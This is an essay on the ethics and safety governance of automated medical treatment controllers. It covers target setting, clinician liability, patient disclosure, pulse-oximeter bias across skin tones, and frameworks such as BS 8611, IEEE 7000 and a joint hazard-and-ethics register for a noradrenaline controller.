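Risk management ends with a judgement that a device's benefits outweigh the harm it may still do. Two settings of the same controller can both meet that standard but suit different people. Suppose an insulin pump can aim for a lower or a higher glucose level. The lower target improves the wearer's chances of keeping her eyes and kidneys healthy for decades, but causes a frightening episode of low glucose every month instead of every year. A woman planning a pregnancy might choose the lower target, while a man who lives alone and drives for a living might choose the higher one. Even exact knowledge of every probability would not show that either choice was wrong.

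### Who should choose the target?

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, gives examples of value judgements built into systems that only advise clinicians. IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to protect quality of life. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses that control glucose, although some patients would accept worse control to avoid dangerously low levels. Hatherley thinks these values do little harm if the clinician knows about them and discusses the options with the patient.

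With a treatment controller, nobody can have that discussion before each dose. It has to take place when someone sets the target.

At level two, a doctor enters the target, such as 65 mmHg, and colleagues can see and question it. Other value judgements are harder to find. The designers of the Japanese anaesthesia controller set a minimum sedative level, which left one patient too deeply sedated. In effect, they had ranked waking during surgery as worse than oversedation. Most patients would probably agree, but a frail patient with more to fear from deep sedation might not.

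Choosing a treatment target sometimes means choosing between grave harms. *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* describes large trials in premature babies that linked higher oxygen targets to more cases of severe eye disease. Taken together, those trials also found more deaths at the lower targets. A controller could hold either range very precisely, but somebody has to decide how much risk to a baby's sight to accept for a better chance of survival.

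In a learned controller, the judgement about how much risk to accept to relieve distress may be a number in the reward. Suppose a sedation controller loses 100 points if the patient dies and 1 point for each hour she spends awake and distressed. If deeper sedation would spare her three hours of distress but raise her risk of death by one percentage point, it would avoid a penalty of 3 points and add an expected penalty of 1 point (0.01 × 100), so the controller would sedate her more deeply. If the penalty for distress were 0.2 points an hour, deeper sedation would avoid a penalty of only 0.6 points, and the controller would leave her awake.

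Nobody at the bedside chose that exchange rate. The sepsis program's reward reflected a similar choice by omission, since it was +1 for every discharge, whether the patient had recovered fully or went home severely disabled.

The manufacturer knows which settings it has tested, so it should fix the outer limits and publish the weights. Within those limits, the patient has the best claim to choose, or her family if she is unconscious. But a family cannot settle a sedation policy in the middle of the night, so hospitals need defaults. A reward fixed for thousands of patients leaves no room for individual choice, so developers would have to involve patients before they train the controller.

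### Can a clinician answer for a dose she could not stop?

People usually deserve blame only for things they could have foreseen and prevented. A nurse supervising a fast AI controller may be unable to do either, because she cannot explain its doses or keep up with them.

A clinician may be blamed for harm she had little chance to prevent. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part of a machine that absorbs unwanted heat. They mainly discuss decision support, where a doctor can at least reject the recommendation, but their example from driving is closer to a treatment controller. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, and they think a driver in the UK would probably still be liable. A nurse whose first alarm sounds as the patient's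 blood pressure collapses would be in a similar position.

Lawton and colleagues trace the problem to the incentives for people who sue. In England and Wales, a patient who sues the manufacturer over a defective product has to identify and prove the defect, which can be very expensive when the software is opaque. A negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence, and the hospital, as the doctor's employer, can pay. The law also judges a product as it was when the manufacturer supplied it, so a fault that a continually learning controller acquired a year later might not count as a defect.

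*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that who is liable matters even when the hospital pays, because a lawsuit can still damage a clinician professionally and personally, and developers who escape liability have little incentive to improve their systems beyond what is profitable. Clinicians may also blame themselves. Lawton and colleagues point out that doctors often cope with a serious error by learning from it, which is hard to do if nobody can explain what went wrong.

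The best argument for holding clinicians answerable is that they make choices before treatment is delivered. No cardiologist can act as fast as an implanted defibrillator, but someone programs it, and AbuBaha and colleagues describe trials in which the programming made a large difference. In one trial with 1,500 patients, settings that made the device wait longer, or respond only to faster heart rhythms, cut the share of patients who received inappropriate treatment from 20% to about 4%. Under the settings that required a faster rhythm, the death rate was also less than half that under conventional programming. A cardiologist who knew these results and ignored them without good reason would bear some responsibility, even if she was not present when the device fired.

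The same approach divides responsibility for the hidden bleed in the earlier example:

| Decision | Who made it | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| To use the controller for this patient | The doctor | It cannot recognise a bleed |
| To let the dose rise sixfold without approval | The manufacturer | A steady pressure can hide a bleed |
| To give the nurse a second patient | The hospital | She would have less time to check |
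| Not to look at the infusion rate | The nurse | The rate, if she had time and the screen showed it |

Only the last row concerns the person nearest the pump. The reply therefore supports holding clinicians responsible for some things, but gives little reason to hold them responsible for everything. It is also weaker for learned controllers, because the cardiologist had trial results to guide her settings, while a doctor configuring a learned dosing policy would have very little guidance.

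Clinicians seem to divide responsibility in a similar way. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI that would prescribe drugs without a clinician's sign-off. In hypothetical cases where a patient came to harm, respondents assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals. They accepted more responsibility themselves when the AI had referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with its choice. Clinicians have an obvious interest in how responsibility is assigned, and prescribing is much slower than closed-loop control. But a controller can also refer some decisions to a clinician, as the one in the septic shock trial did with repeated large changes, and a clinician who has time to examine the patient can fairly be held responsible for those decisions.

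Even when everyone acts reasonably, the controller may still harm a patient. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for clinicians and software companies to pool this risk through insurance, which would compensate the patient without first finding someone to blame. If a company's premiums rose with the harm its products caused, the company would also have a reason to improve those products.

### Should patients know that a controller is treating them?

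Many ethicists think clinicians must tell patients when they use AI. Hatherley disagrees, but limits the argument to decision support that does not change after approval, which excludes systems that deliver treatment or keep learning. Several of Hatherley's replies to the arguments for disclosure are also weaker when the system itself delivers treatment.

| Argument for telling patients | Hatherley's reply | Does the reply hold for a controller? |
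|---|---|---|
| AI creates serious risks | Hospitals should fix those risks or not use the system | Mostly, but patients normally hear about the remaining risks of a treatment |
| Patients have a right to refuse AI | A right to refuse any involvement of AI is far too broad | Only partly, because a narrower right would be enough |
| The information could change a patient's decision | AI is one influence among many, like a half-remembered lecture | No, because the controller delivers the treatment |
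| AI brings in values the patient may not share | The clinician still decides with the patient | Only if they can set the target together |

The right to refuse AI shows most clearly how controllers differ from decision support. A weak version of the right covers only treatment planning done entirely by AI, while a strong version covers any use of AI. A clinician always takes part in decision support, so an argument for disclosing it based on this right needs the strong version. Hatherley objects that the strong version would require hospitals to run parallel services for people who refuse AI, perhaps even for X-rays. The weak version may be enough for a controller that chooses each dose. Hospitals also need staff who can dose by hand when the controller fails, so they already have most of what they need to honour a refusal, though each one would take nursing time.

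Hatherley's strongest point also applies to controllers. A hospital could use a patient's signed form to excuse an unsafe device, as if warning the patient had dealt with the danger.

Another objection is that nobody tells patients which formula runs their ventilator. This is a reason to disclose the facts that matter to patients, whether or not the device counts as AI. A patient about to have surgery probably has no use for the word "algorithm", but she might want to know that a machine will adjust her anaesthetic, that an anaesthetist will stay in the room, and that she can choose manual dosing.

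Septic shock leaves no time for a conversation about consent, so doctors would have to treat first and explain later. A patient with an implant, by contrast, may live with it for ten years. If its dosing rule changes in the third year, she has agreed to a device that no longer behaves as her doctor described. Asking for her consent to every minor update would be tiresome, but she could agree at the start to certain kinds of change and be told about any that affect what she might feel or need to do.

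### What does a hospital owe a patient after harm?

Hospitals in England have a legal duty of candour. After a serious safety incident, they must tell the patient the known facts and apologise. In *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) argue that opaque systems can prevent clinicians from giving a meaningful explanation.

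In a hypothetical case involving decision support, a triage program rates a confused 58-year-old woman as low risk for sepsis. Staff therefore see other patients first, and she goes into septic shock. She had been taking a beta-blocker, which slowed her heart and hid a sign the program relied on heavily. The clinicians cannot find out why the program gave so little weight to her confusion, and the company refuses to explain how the software works.

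Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. Doctors often do not know why a patient deteriorated, but they can usually question the people involved and reconstruct their reasoning. Here the system's design and the company's secrecy rule that out. Ibrahim and Hudson want an explanation to cover the main patient data behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and how reliable the system is for patients like this one. If a high-risk system foreseeably prevents such explanations, they think hospitals should presume that using it is unethical.

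That goes well beyond the legal duty, and they accept that the law does not require certainty. A hospital can honestly tell a patient that it does not know why a program misjudged her. Their argument is stronger as an account of what she deserves, but a hospital would also have to consider how many patients an opaque system saves.

A complete log would satisfy much of the legal duty for a controller that acts. After the hidden bleed, the hospital could show the family every pressure reading, every dose, and the formula connecting them. With a learned controller, the hospital could still show what the device did and when, but it might not be able to explain why.

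A controller's log helps only if someone reads it, so hospitals could review the log whenever a patient collapses unexpectedly, even when the illness seems to explain the collapse.

### What if the sensor is less accurate for some patients?

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It can read too high in people with darker skin. When it does, any controller that adjusts oxygen based on this reading will treat them as better oxygenated than they are.

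Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, compared five fingertip models with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive care patients in England. They measured skin tone with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies had relied on ethnicity. On average, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. The missed cases are more worrying. When a patient's true saturation was 92% or less, the oximeter showed more than 94% this often:

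| Skin tone | Low oxygen missed (range across five models) |
|---|---|
| Lighter | 1.2% to 26.9% |
| Darker | 7.6% to 62.2% |

The health service had given people these models to use at home, whereas a controller would normally be guided by hospital monitors. Other evidence is less consistent. In the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), oximeters often read too low in critically ill adults, but 20% of readings were too high, and these were more common in patients with darker skin. In *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a review of 44 studies, most studies found overestimation in darker skin, but several did not. Only 11 had measured skin tone.

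The largest gap is in evidence from the controllers themselves. The SAVE-O2 AI trial tested a device that adjusted oxygen without waiting for a clinician, in 300 adults at four American hospitals. Critical Care Reviews describes the device as a trend-based closed loop, so it may not have learned its rule from data, despite the "AI" in the trial's name. Patients on the device spent 85% of the time with a blood-oxygen reading between 90% and 96%, compared with 63% when staff adjusted the oxygen by hand.

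Douin's *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* reports that the investigators deliberately enrolled people with a range of skin tones, and that 65 of the 300 participants had dark skin. The controller improved time in range for people with light, medium and dark skin, but the groups were too small to rule out differences between them.

This result is encouraging about control but provides almost no evidence about the sensor's bias, because the trial measured success with pulse oximeters and did not check them against arterial blood. A patient whose oximeter read 93% while her true saturation was 88% would have counted as a success. Each patient wore a second oximeter, a useful safeguard, but both could read too high for the same reason. The choice of sensor clearly mattered, since the controller's advantage was 28 percentage points when measured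 by its own oximeter and 14 when measured by the hospital's.

Better control could even make the bias more harmful. Suppose one patient's oximeter reads 3 points too high. Staff adjusting oxygen by hand tend to give more than necessary, and readings in the trial's manual group were above 96% for 29% of the time. When her reading is 97%, her true saturation is 94%, which is fine. The trial's controller aimed for 92% to 94%, so it would hold her reading at about 93% and her true saturation at about 90%. Manual care is less precise, but its excess oxygen would give her some protection. However, the controller also reduced the time readings spent below 88%, from 3.6% to 2.0%, which could help her. Without arterial samples, nobody knows which effect was larger.

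An acceptable average risk can conceal unfairness between groups of patients. Imagine 1,000 patients on an oxygen controller, 100 of them with dark skin. If the controller leaves 12 of those 100 and 18 of the other 900 with dangerously low oxygen, the overall rate is 3%. A manufacturer whose limit was 5% could approve the device, even though the risk was six times as high for patients with dark skin as for the others.

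Staff could compare each patient's oximeter reading with an arterial sample and adjust the target accordingly. They would have to repeat the check, since Martin and colleagues found that the error changed with the oxygen level. Raising the target for everyone with dark skin would be a crude remedy, because the error varies between individuals and some would get too much oxygen. Better sensors would help most. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports that ISO and the FDA are updating their requirements to reduce these differences. Trials also need to include the people at risk. *Closed–loop oxygen usage during invasive mechanical ventilation of pediatric patients (CLOUDIMPP)*, which tested automatic oxygen control in ventilated children, included nobody in the two darkest categories of a standard six-category skin scale.

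### Who controls a brain stimulator?

Electrical stimulation for Parkinson's disease can occasionally make people elated or impulsive. This may change their judgement, including how they judge the treatment itself.

In 2004, Dutch doctors described an extreme case involving ordinary constant stimulation. A man with Parkinson's disease could move but was manic with the stimulator on, and was clear-headed but bedridden with it off. While it was off, the doctors asked him to choose, and he chose to have it on, knowing he would have to live in a psychiatric hospital.

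One patient was asked to decide about his treatment when the stimulation was not affecting his mind. Patients with adaptive stimulators could also decide in advance, for example, on the highest current the device may use and who may lower it if their behaviour changes. A sceptic could ask why the earlier decision should count for more than what the patient wants later. Someone who feels more confident with the stimulator on may sincerely prefer to be that way, and doctors do not usually overrule people for liking the effects of an antidepressant.

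Adaptive stimulation makes it harder to tell whether treatment has changed a patient's behaviour. Suppose a retired teacher with an adaptive stimulator starts spending her savings. She says she has not felt so well in years, but her husband says she is not herself. The cause could be the stimulation, her Parkinson's drugs, or relief at being able to go out again. With constant stimulation, her doctor could check whether the spending began after the last change in settings. An adaptive device changes the current throughout the day, so the doctor would need to compare its log with a diary of her behaviour.

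There is also a good argument that these devices increase a patient's control over her life. Parkinson's disease took away her ability to move when she wanted to, and the stimulator restored some of it. She can be in charge without approving each change in current, just as she does not approve each heartbeat, but she needs a way to change her mind. A switch that returned the device to constant stimulation would help more than an off switch, because stopping stimulation could leave her unable to move.

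The choice of target becomes more personal when the device treats mood. In 2021, researchers in San Francisco reported on one woman with severe depression whose implant stimulated her brain when it detected a pattern of activity linked to her symptoms. Whoever sets the threshold on such a device helps decide how low a patient can feel before it responds. After a death in the family, the patient might want it to respond less.

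## How can safety management and ethical assessment be combined?

A hospital that wants to test a treatment controller usually handles safety and ethics in separate documents. The manufacturer's risk file lists hazards and controls, while a research ethics committee reads the trial protocol. Each document can rely on an assumption that neither has established.

Suppose the protocol for the noradrenaline controller requires a nurse to supervise every patient. The committee approves this as human oversight and assumes that the manufacturer has tested it. The risk file lists the same nurse as the control for a hidden bleed, with a miss rate of 5% that the engineers guessed. The protocol and the risk file now both depend on this rate, which nobody has measured.

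A manufacturer can also accept a remaining risk in its risk file without considering who bears it. In the earlier example of an oxygen controller, the overall risk of 3% was below the manufacturer's limit, although patients with dark skin faced six times the risk of everyone else. An ethics committee would probably object to that difference, but it might see only the overall figure.

Engineers and ethicists have tried to combine safety management and ethical assessment by adding ethical harms to the hazard list, by turning values into design requirements, and by extending the safety case into an argument about ethics.

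### Adding ethical harms to the hazard list

The British standard BS 8611 applies the method of ordinary risk assessment to a wider range of harms. It defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of such harm (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025, *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*). The standard lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics* gives loss of trust, deception and unemployment as examples of societal hazards.

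The designer identifies the hazards and the people they could affect, assesses each risk, reduces it, and checks that the reduction worked. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade-press summary of the first edition, describes an order of controls much like that of ISO 14971, with ethical design ahead of added safeguards. It also quotes the benchmark that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator doing the same thing. The team would compare the noradrenaline controller with a nurse adjusting the pump by hand. They would have to do this separately for each hazard, because the controller is better at holding the blood pressure but worse at revealing a bleed.

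BS 8611 is guidance, and manufacturers cannot claim to comply with it. It was also written for robots, including medical robots according to BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), the publisher's description of the current edition. Few people would call a syringe pump a robot, so the manufacturer of a treatment controller would be applying a method written for a different kind of device.

*Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues, 2022) describes how a German team combined ethical assessment with safety management while helping to develop a nursing robot arm that turns and holds bedridden patients. The robot would act rather than advise, but it would not choose or deliver drugs. The team collected ethical risks from published research, a legal expert, three focus groups with 16 nurses in total, and interviews with four patients and four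 relatives. None of the participants had used the robot because it was at such an early stage. A healthcare researcher and an engineer then added the risks to the robot's ISO 14971 risk analysis, and the team matched each risk with requirements and a way of checking them.

Many concerns came up in more than one group, but the emphasis differed. When the nurses named their most important concerns, they mentioned safety ten times, the effort of using the robot eight times and staffing levels once. Six of the eight patients and relatives raised staffing, because they feared that managers would count the robot as a nurse. None of the participants mentioned the risk, identified in the published research, that the robot might fail to detect the leg of a patient with black skin.

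Nielsen and colleagues found the standard helpful because it helped them go beyond listing risks and brought ethical work close to the engineering. They also noted that it doesn't cover how to involve users, and that it starts from what to avoid, so it is less useful for working out what a good device would do.

### Building values into requirements

IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineering organisation IEEE (2021), describes a process in which a team asks stakeholders what they want a system to protect or promote, ranks these values, and traces them through the system's concept into its requirements and design. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) presents the approach as one framework for innovation, risk management and software engineering.

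The noradrenaline controller's target shows how one value could be traced:

| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Value | Patients and families should have a say in the risks of treatment |
| What the system must allow | A doctor considers the target for each patient before automatic control starts |
| Design requirement | The target field starts empty, and the doctor enters a number and a reason |
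| Test | Twenty doctors set up the controller for simulated patients who need different targets |

An ordinary risk file might never include the second row, because a default target of 65 mmHg is safe for most patients. Engineers can also trace a design choice back to its reason, so if one later wants to save time by filling in 65 automatically, the record shows why the field was left empty.

The standard gives much less guidance on how to meet a requirement. The version adopted internationally (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022) states that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. A team could trace a fairness requirement to a sensor and still not know how large an error to allow in each group of patients.

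The medical evidence is limited here too. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) uses a telemedicine start-up as a proof of concept, one of four case studies of the method. Telemedicine raises few of the problems of supervising a device that changes a dose every five minutes.

### Extending the safety case to an ethics argument

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) uses the structure of a safety case to argue that a use of an AI system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected by it could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Safety is one part of this argument because avoiding harm is an ethical aim.

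The argument begins with three tables, which record the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's control over their own lives. Combined for the noradrenaline controller, they might start like this:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Steadier blood pressure | A hidden bleed | They are too ill to discuss the target |
| Nurses | Fewer adjustments by hand | Blame for a missed bleed | They answer for doses they did not choose |
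| The hospital | More patients per nurse | Lawsuits | None |

The team then looks for unacceptable combinations of risk and benefit. Porter and colleagues rule out any arrangement in which a group bears risk without benefit, and they require compensation for anyone who bears risk for a minimal benefit. Suppose the hospital uses the time saved to give each nurse another patient. The nurses' work is no lighter, and they are more likely to miss a bleed and take the blame. Under this rule, the hospital could not go ahead until it changed the staffing or gave the nurses something in return. If it could do neither, the working assumption is that it should not use the device.

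Next, the team checks whether the device would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups compare their intuitions, ethical principles and the practical facts, and propose changes until they can all accept the result. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to be present so that the richest participants do not dominate.

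This method would probably reveal that nobody had tested whether the nurse could intervene. The argument has to include evidence that people can physically intervene and have enough time, knowledge and skill to do so, rather than just a promise that someone will be watching.

However, Porter and colleagues leave responsibility for a separate argument, so they do not fully address the blame in the second row. They also accept that nobody has settled how to measure harms that are not physical. Their only worked example is an imaginary fleet of driverless taxis. The closest medical case is Festor and colleagues' safety analysis of the AI Clinician. Their results could support the part of the argument about harm, but they did not argue that the benefits and risks would be distributed fairly.

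### The Oxford proposal

*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) gives clinicians and managers three steps for deciding whether to use an AI system. The first is to assess technical robustness by asking whether there is a reasonable scientific case for the intended use. The second is to assess feasibility, which covers anything that could make the system fail in practice, from old equipment to biased data. The third is to evaluate harms and benefits.

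The result places the system in one of three categories, and the category determines how cautious the hospital should be:

| Category | Ethics committee | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk (standard use) | No approval needed | Monitoring during routine use |
| Moderate risk (innovative use) | Approval needed | A comparison with current care, such as a randomised trial |
| High risk (experimental use) | Approval needed | Early clinical studies of safety and usefulness |

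The hospital also considers cost and patient consent. It reviews the controller's category as the system changes, so an update could move the controller from standard back to experimental use.

Allen and colleagues calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm, its severity and the uncertainty of the estimates, where uncertainty is one divided by confidence. This sensibly makes a poorly understood harm count for more. But they give the same formula for benefits, so a poorly understood benefit counts for more as well. Suppose that a hospital is only 50% confident in its estimates for the noradrenaline controller, which makes the uncertainty 2:

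| | Formula as published | With uncertain benefits discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a missed bleed | 0.002 × 100 × 2 = 0.40 | 0.002 × 100 × 2 = 0.40 |
| Benefit of steadier pressure | 0.3 × 1 × 2 = 0.60 | 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.15 |

The published formula favours using the controller, and does so more strongly when the evidence of benefit is weaker. Multiplying benefits by confidence instead would fix this. Allen and colleagues set no numerical cut-offs and leave the final weighing to discussion, so a careful hospital might still notice the problem.

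Human oversight is another weak point in the proposal. Its detailed case is Consent-GPT, an imaginary language model that talks to patients before surgery. A surgeon would review every conversation at first, and later perhaps only the ones flagged as difficult. The noradrenaline controller sets 288 doses a day for each patient, so nobody could review them all, and it would not flag a hidden bleed. Like Consent-GPT, the proposal's other examples do not deliver treatment.

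The Oxford and York methods can also lead to different verdicts. If experts reasonably disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, Allen and colleagues would let the hospital consider going ahead, because this allows medicine to learn. Under the York approach, expert disagreement would not be enough, because the patients and nurses who bear the risk might still have good reason to refuse. The Oxford proposal is quicker and gives a hospital a next step, but the York approach is better for identifying who would be worse off.

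### A joint register for the noradrenaline controller

A hospital could combine safety management and ethical assessment in one register that uses the same columns for safety hazards and ethical wrongs. The example registers in Winfield and colleagues, for imaginary robot swarms, give each risk a category, a level and a way to reduce it. In their analysis of the AI Clinician, Festor and colleagues also recorded evidence and caveats, such as the lack of an agreed threshold for low blood pressure. The register below adds columns for who decides and what would make them stop.

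The panel in the register consists of an intensive care doctor, a nurse, an equipment engineer and a patient representative. All the details are invented.

| Hazard or wrong | Who it affects | Control | Evidence required | Who decides | What triggers suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked bleeding: the dose climbs while the pressure looks normal | Patients who bleed | Dose limit, and an alarm when the dose doubles | In simulation, no more than 10% of nurses take over 15 minutes to respond | The panel | Over 10% of these alarms go unanswered for 15 minutes in any month |
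| Biased sensor: the cuff that checks the catheter reads too high on large arms | Patients with large arms | Several cuff sizes, and a size check before starting | Cuff and catheter readings compared in each arm-size group | The manufacturer before sale, then the panel | Average error above 5 mmHg in any group |
| Contested target: 65 mmHg is wrong for this patient | The patient and family | No default target | An audit of the reasons that doctors enter | The doctor, with the patient or family where possible | A quarter of targets in an audit have no reason |
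| Silent update: new software changes what a rising dose means | Patients and nurses | No installation without a notice and a new test | Nurses who have read the notice still detect a simulated bleed | The panel, which can refuse the update | A ward runs a version that its staff know nothing about |
| Unfair blame: a nurse answers for a bleed she had no fair chance to notice | The nurse | Investigators read the device log and staffing record first | An outside review of past investigations | The chief nurse and a staff representative | Disciplinary action starts before anyone has read the log |

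Suspension has to mean different things in different rows. For masked bleeding, the hospital would stop putting new patients on the controller. For unfair blame, it would suspend the disciplinary case, because switching off a working pump would harm patients without helping the nurse.

The third row depends on people being willing to state their values. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that judging an AI system's performance requires this anyway, and that it is an opportunity to make explicit the values doctors often leave unspoken. Somebody has to read the entries, because the software would accept a reason as vague as "usual target".

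### Following masked bleeding from design to update

At the design stage, the joint team limits the dose to 0.10 above its starting rate unless someone approves more. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 10 will bleed and 60 will need a higher dose for other reasons. The limit protects the 10 but makes the 60 wait for approval. The team could compare the two totals in a risk file. It also asks whether the 60 could reasonably object, and concludes that they couldn't, because nobody knows at the start which patients will bleed and the limit protects them all. Patients with large arms have a much stronger objection to the cuff, because everyone can tell in advance who will bear that risk.

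The manufacturer then tests the alarm with 60 nurses, each looking after two simulated patients. Nine (15%) take longer than 15 minutes to respond, so the design fails. Seven of the nine were with their other patient and could not hear the alarm. The manufacturer changes the design so that the alarm also goes to the nurse in charge, and repeats the test with 60 new nurses. This time three (5%) are late, although with so few nurses the true rate could be as high as 14%.

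The panel accepts this for a trial on one ward. The ethics committee now reads that 3 of 60 nurses responded late under stated conditions, whereas the old protocol would have included only a promise that a nurse would supervise. The committee can ask whether the ward has the same staffing as the test, and whether a 5% rate of late responses is acceptable for patients who cannot consent.

After the trial, the hospital puts the controller into routine use. In the third month, the log shows 40 alarms for a doubled dose. Seven of them (17.5%) went unanswered for 15 minutes, so the panel stops new use. The panel learns that managers had been giving each nurse a third patient, a condition nobody had tested. It can insist on a return to two patients because the hospital gave it that power when it approved the device. Winfield and colleagues propose a similar board for robot swarms, with authority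 to require changes and a probationary period of closer monitoring that restarts after a serious accident.

A year later, the manufacturer offers an update that changes the dose more gradually. In the same simulated bleed, the dose now doubles at 15:30 instead of 14:55, so the alarm comes 35 minutes later. Because the register links the alarm to masked bleeding, the panel asks for a lower alarm threshold. It also asks for another test with nurses, because the lower threshold will cause more needless alarms and so the earlier test result no longer applies.

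### Can an ethical wrong have a score?

Multiplying probability by severity makes sense for bleeding, where a hospital can reasonably accept a tiny chance of serious harm, but it works badly for unfair blame. If a hospital blames one nurse in 1,000 for something she could not have prevented, the low rate does not make it fair to her, and steadier blood pressure for patients does not make up for it. With a single score, the hospital could end up accepting unfair blame in exchange for better blood pressure control.

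This is a good reason not to score every row, but a register doesn't need a score in every row. Winfield and colleagues rate only how likely each ethical risk is, as high, medium or low. Under the York argument, some outcomes are unacceptable whatever the total benefit, such as one group bearing risk without benefiting. In the same way, the hospital can count how often investigators skip the log without assigning a number to blame.

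Some medical ethicists go further and argue that hard cases are unique, so fixed principles distort them. Porter and colleagues reply that principles can be combined with comparisons between cases and always require judgement. This reply is reasonable, but it means two competent panels could fill in the same register differently. They could also disagree about an acceptable rate of missed bleeds, since that too is a value judgement.

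### Will the register become a formality?

A combined safety and ethics assessment could easily become a checklist. Staff who have to complete a document before they can use a device will learn which answers get approved. Porter and colleagues warn against treating their own template as a checklist, and they discuss the criticism that ethical principles are ineffective because nobody enforces them.

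The most useful protection against the register becoming a formality is a column of criteria that the system can fail. The alarm test, for example, had a pass mark set before anyone ran it, and the design failed. A register is probably already a formality if every control is "staff training" and no suspension trigger has a numerical threshold.

If a hospital merges the two processes, an ethics committee that helps to write the register will find it harder to reject, and a manufacturer might argue that good safety results outweigh an unfair burden. The hospital can instead share the register but keep the decisions separate, so that the ethics committee judges the trial independently and either body can stop it.

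### Can small hospitals manage this?

A hospital with one part-time equipment engineer cannot build an ethics case for every pump. But the manufacturer can do much of the work once for all buyers, including the alarm test and the comparison of cuffs. Each hospital would then add details of its staffing, the names of the people who decide, and a monthly review of the log. Several small hospitals could share a panel.

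Consulting the people affected need not take much of their time. Nielsen and colleagues ran two-hour focus groups with 16 nurses, which took 32 hours of the nurses' time in total, and no patient or relative spoke for more than 26 minutes. Preparation and analysis would take much longer. The Oxford proposal also saves effort by exempting low-risk systems from ethics approval, but a device that controls noradrenaline would be unlikely to qualify.

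Some hospitals will still be unable to do their share. A hospital whose staff don't have time to count unanswered alarms once a month probably can't answer them either, and should probably not be using the controller.

### Has a combined process improved outcomes?

None of the applications described here shows that combining safety management and ethical assessment has improved outcomes. Nielsen and colleagues identified risks, requirements and ways to check them, but their robot was not yet in use, so they had no patient outcomes to measure. *EHAZOP* (2024) reports a trial workshop on the ethical hazards of an assistive robot, but the five participants were the people who wrote the paper. Most illustrations of the York and Oxford methods use imaginary systems.

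According to Porter and colleagues, early signs of success would be that people can carry out the method, that it reveals problems other methods miss, and that it leads to changes that make a system's effects fairer. The nursing robot project provides evidence of the first, since the team completed the process, and a little evidence of the second. Many of the risks in published research also came up in the interviews and focus groups, but other risks, such as environmental damage, came only from the research or the team's own members. It is still unknown whether the finished robot will be safer or fairer as a result.
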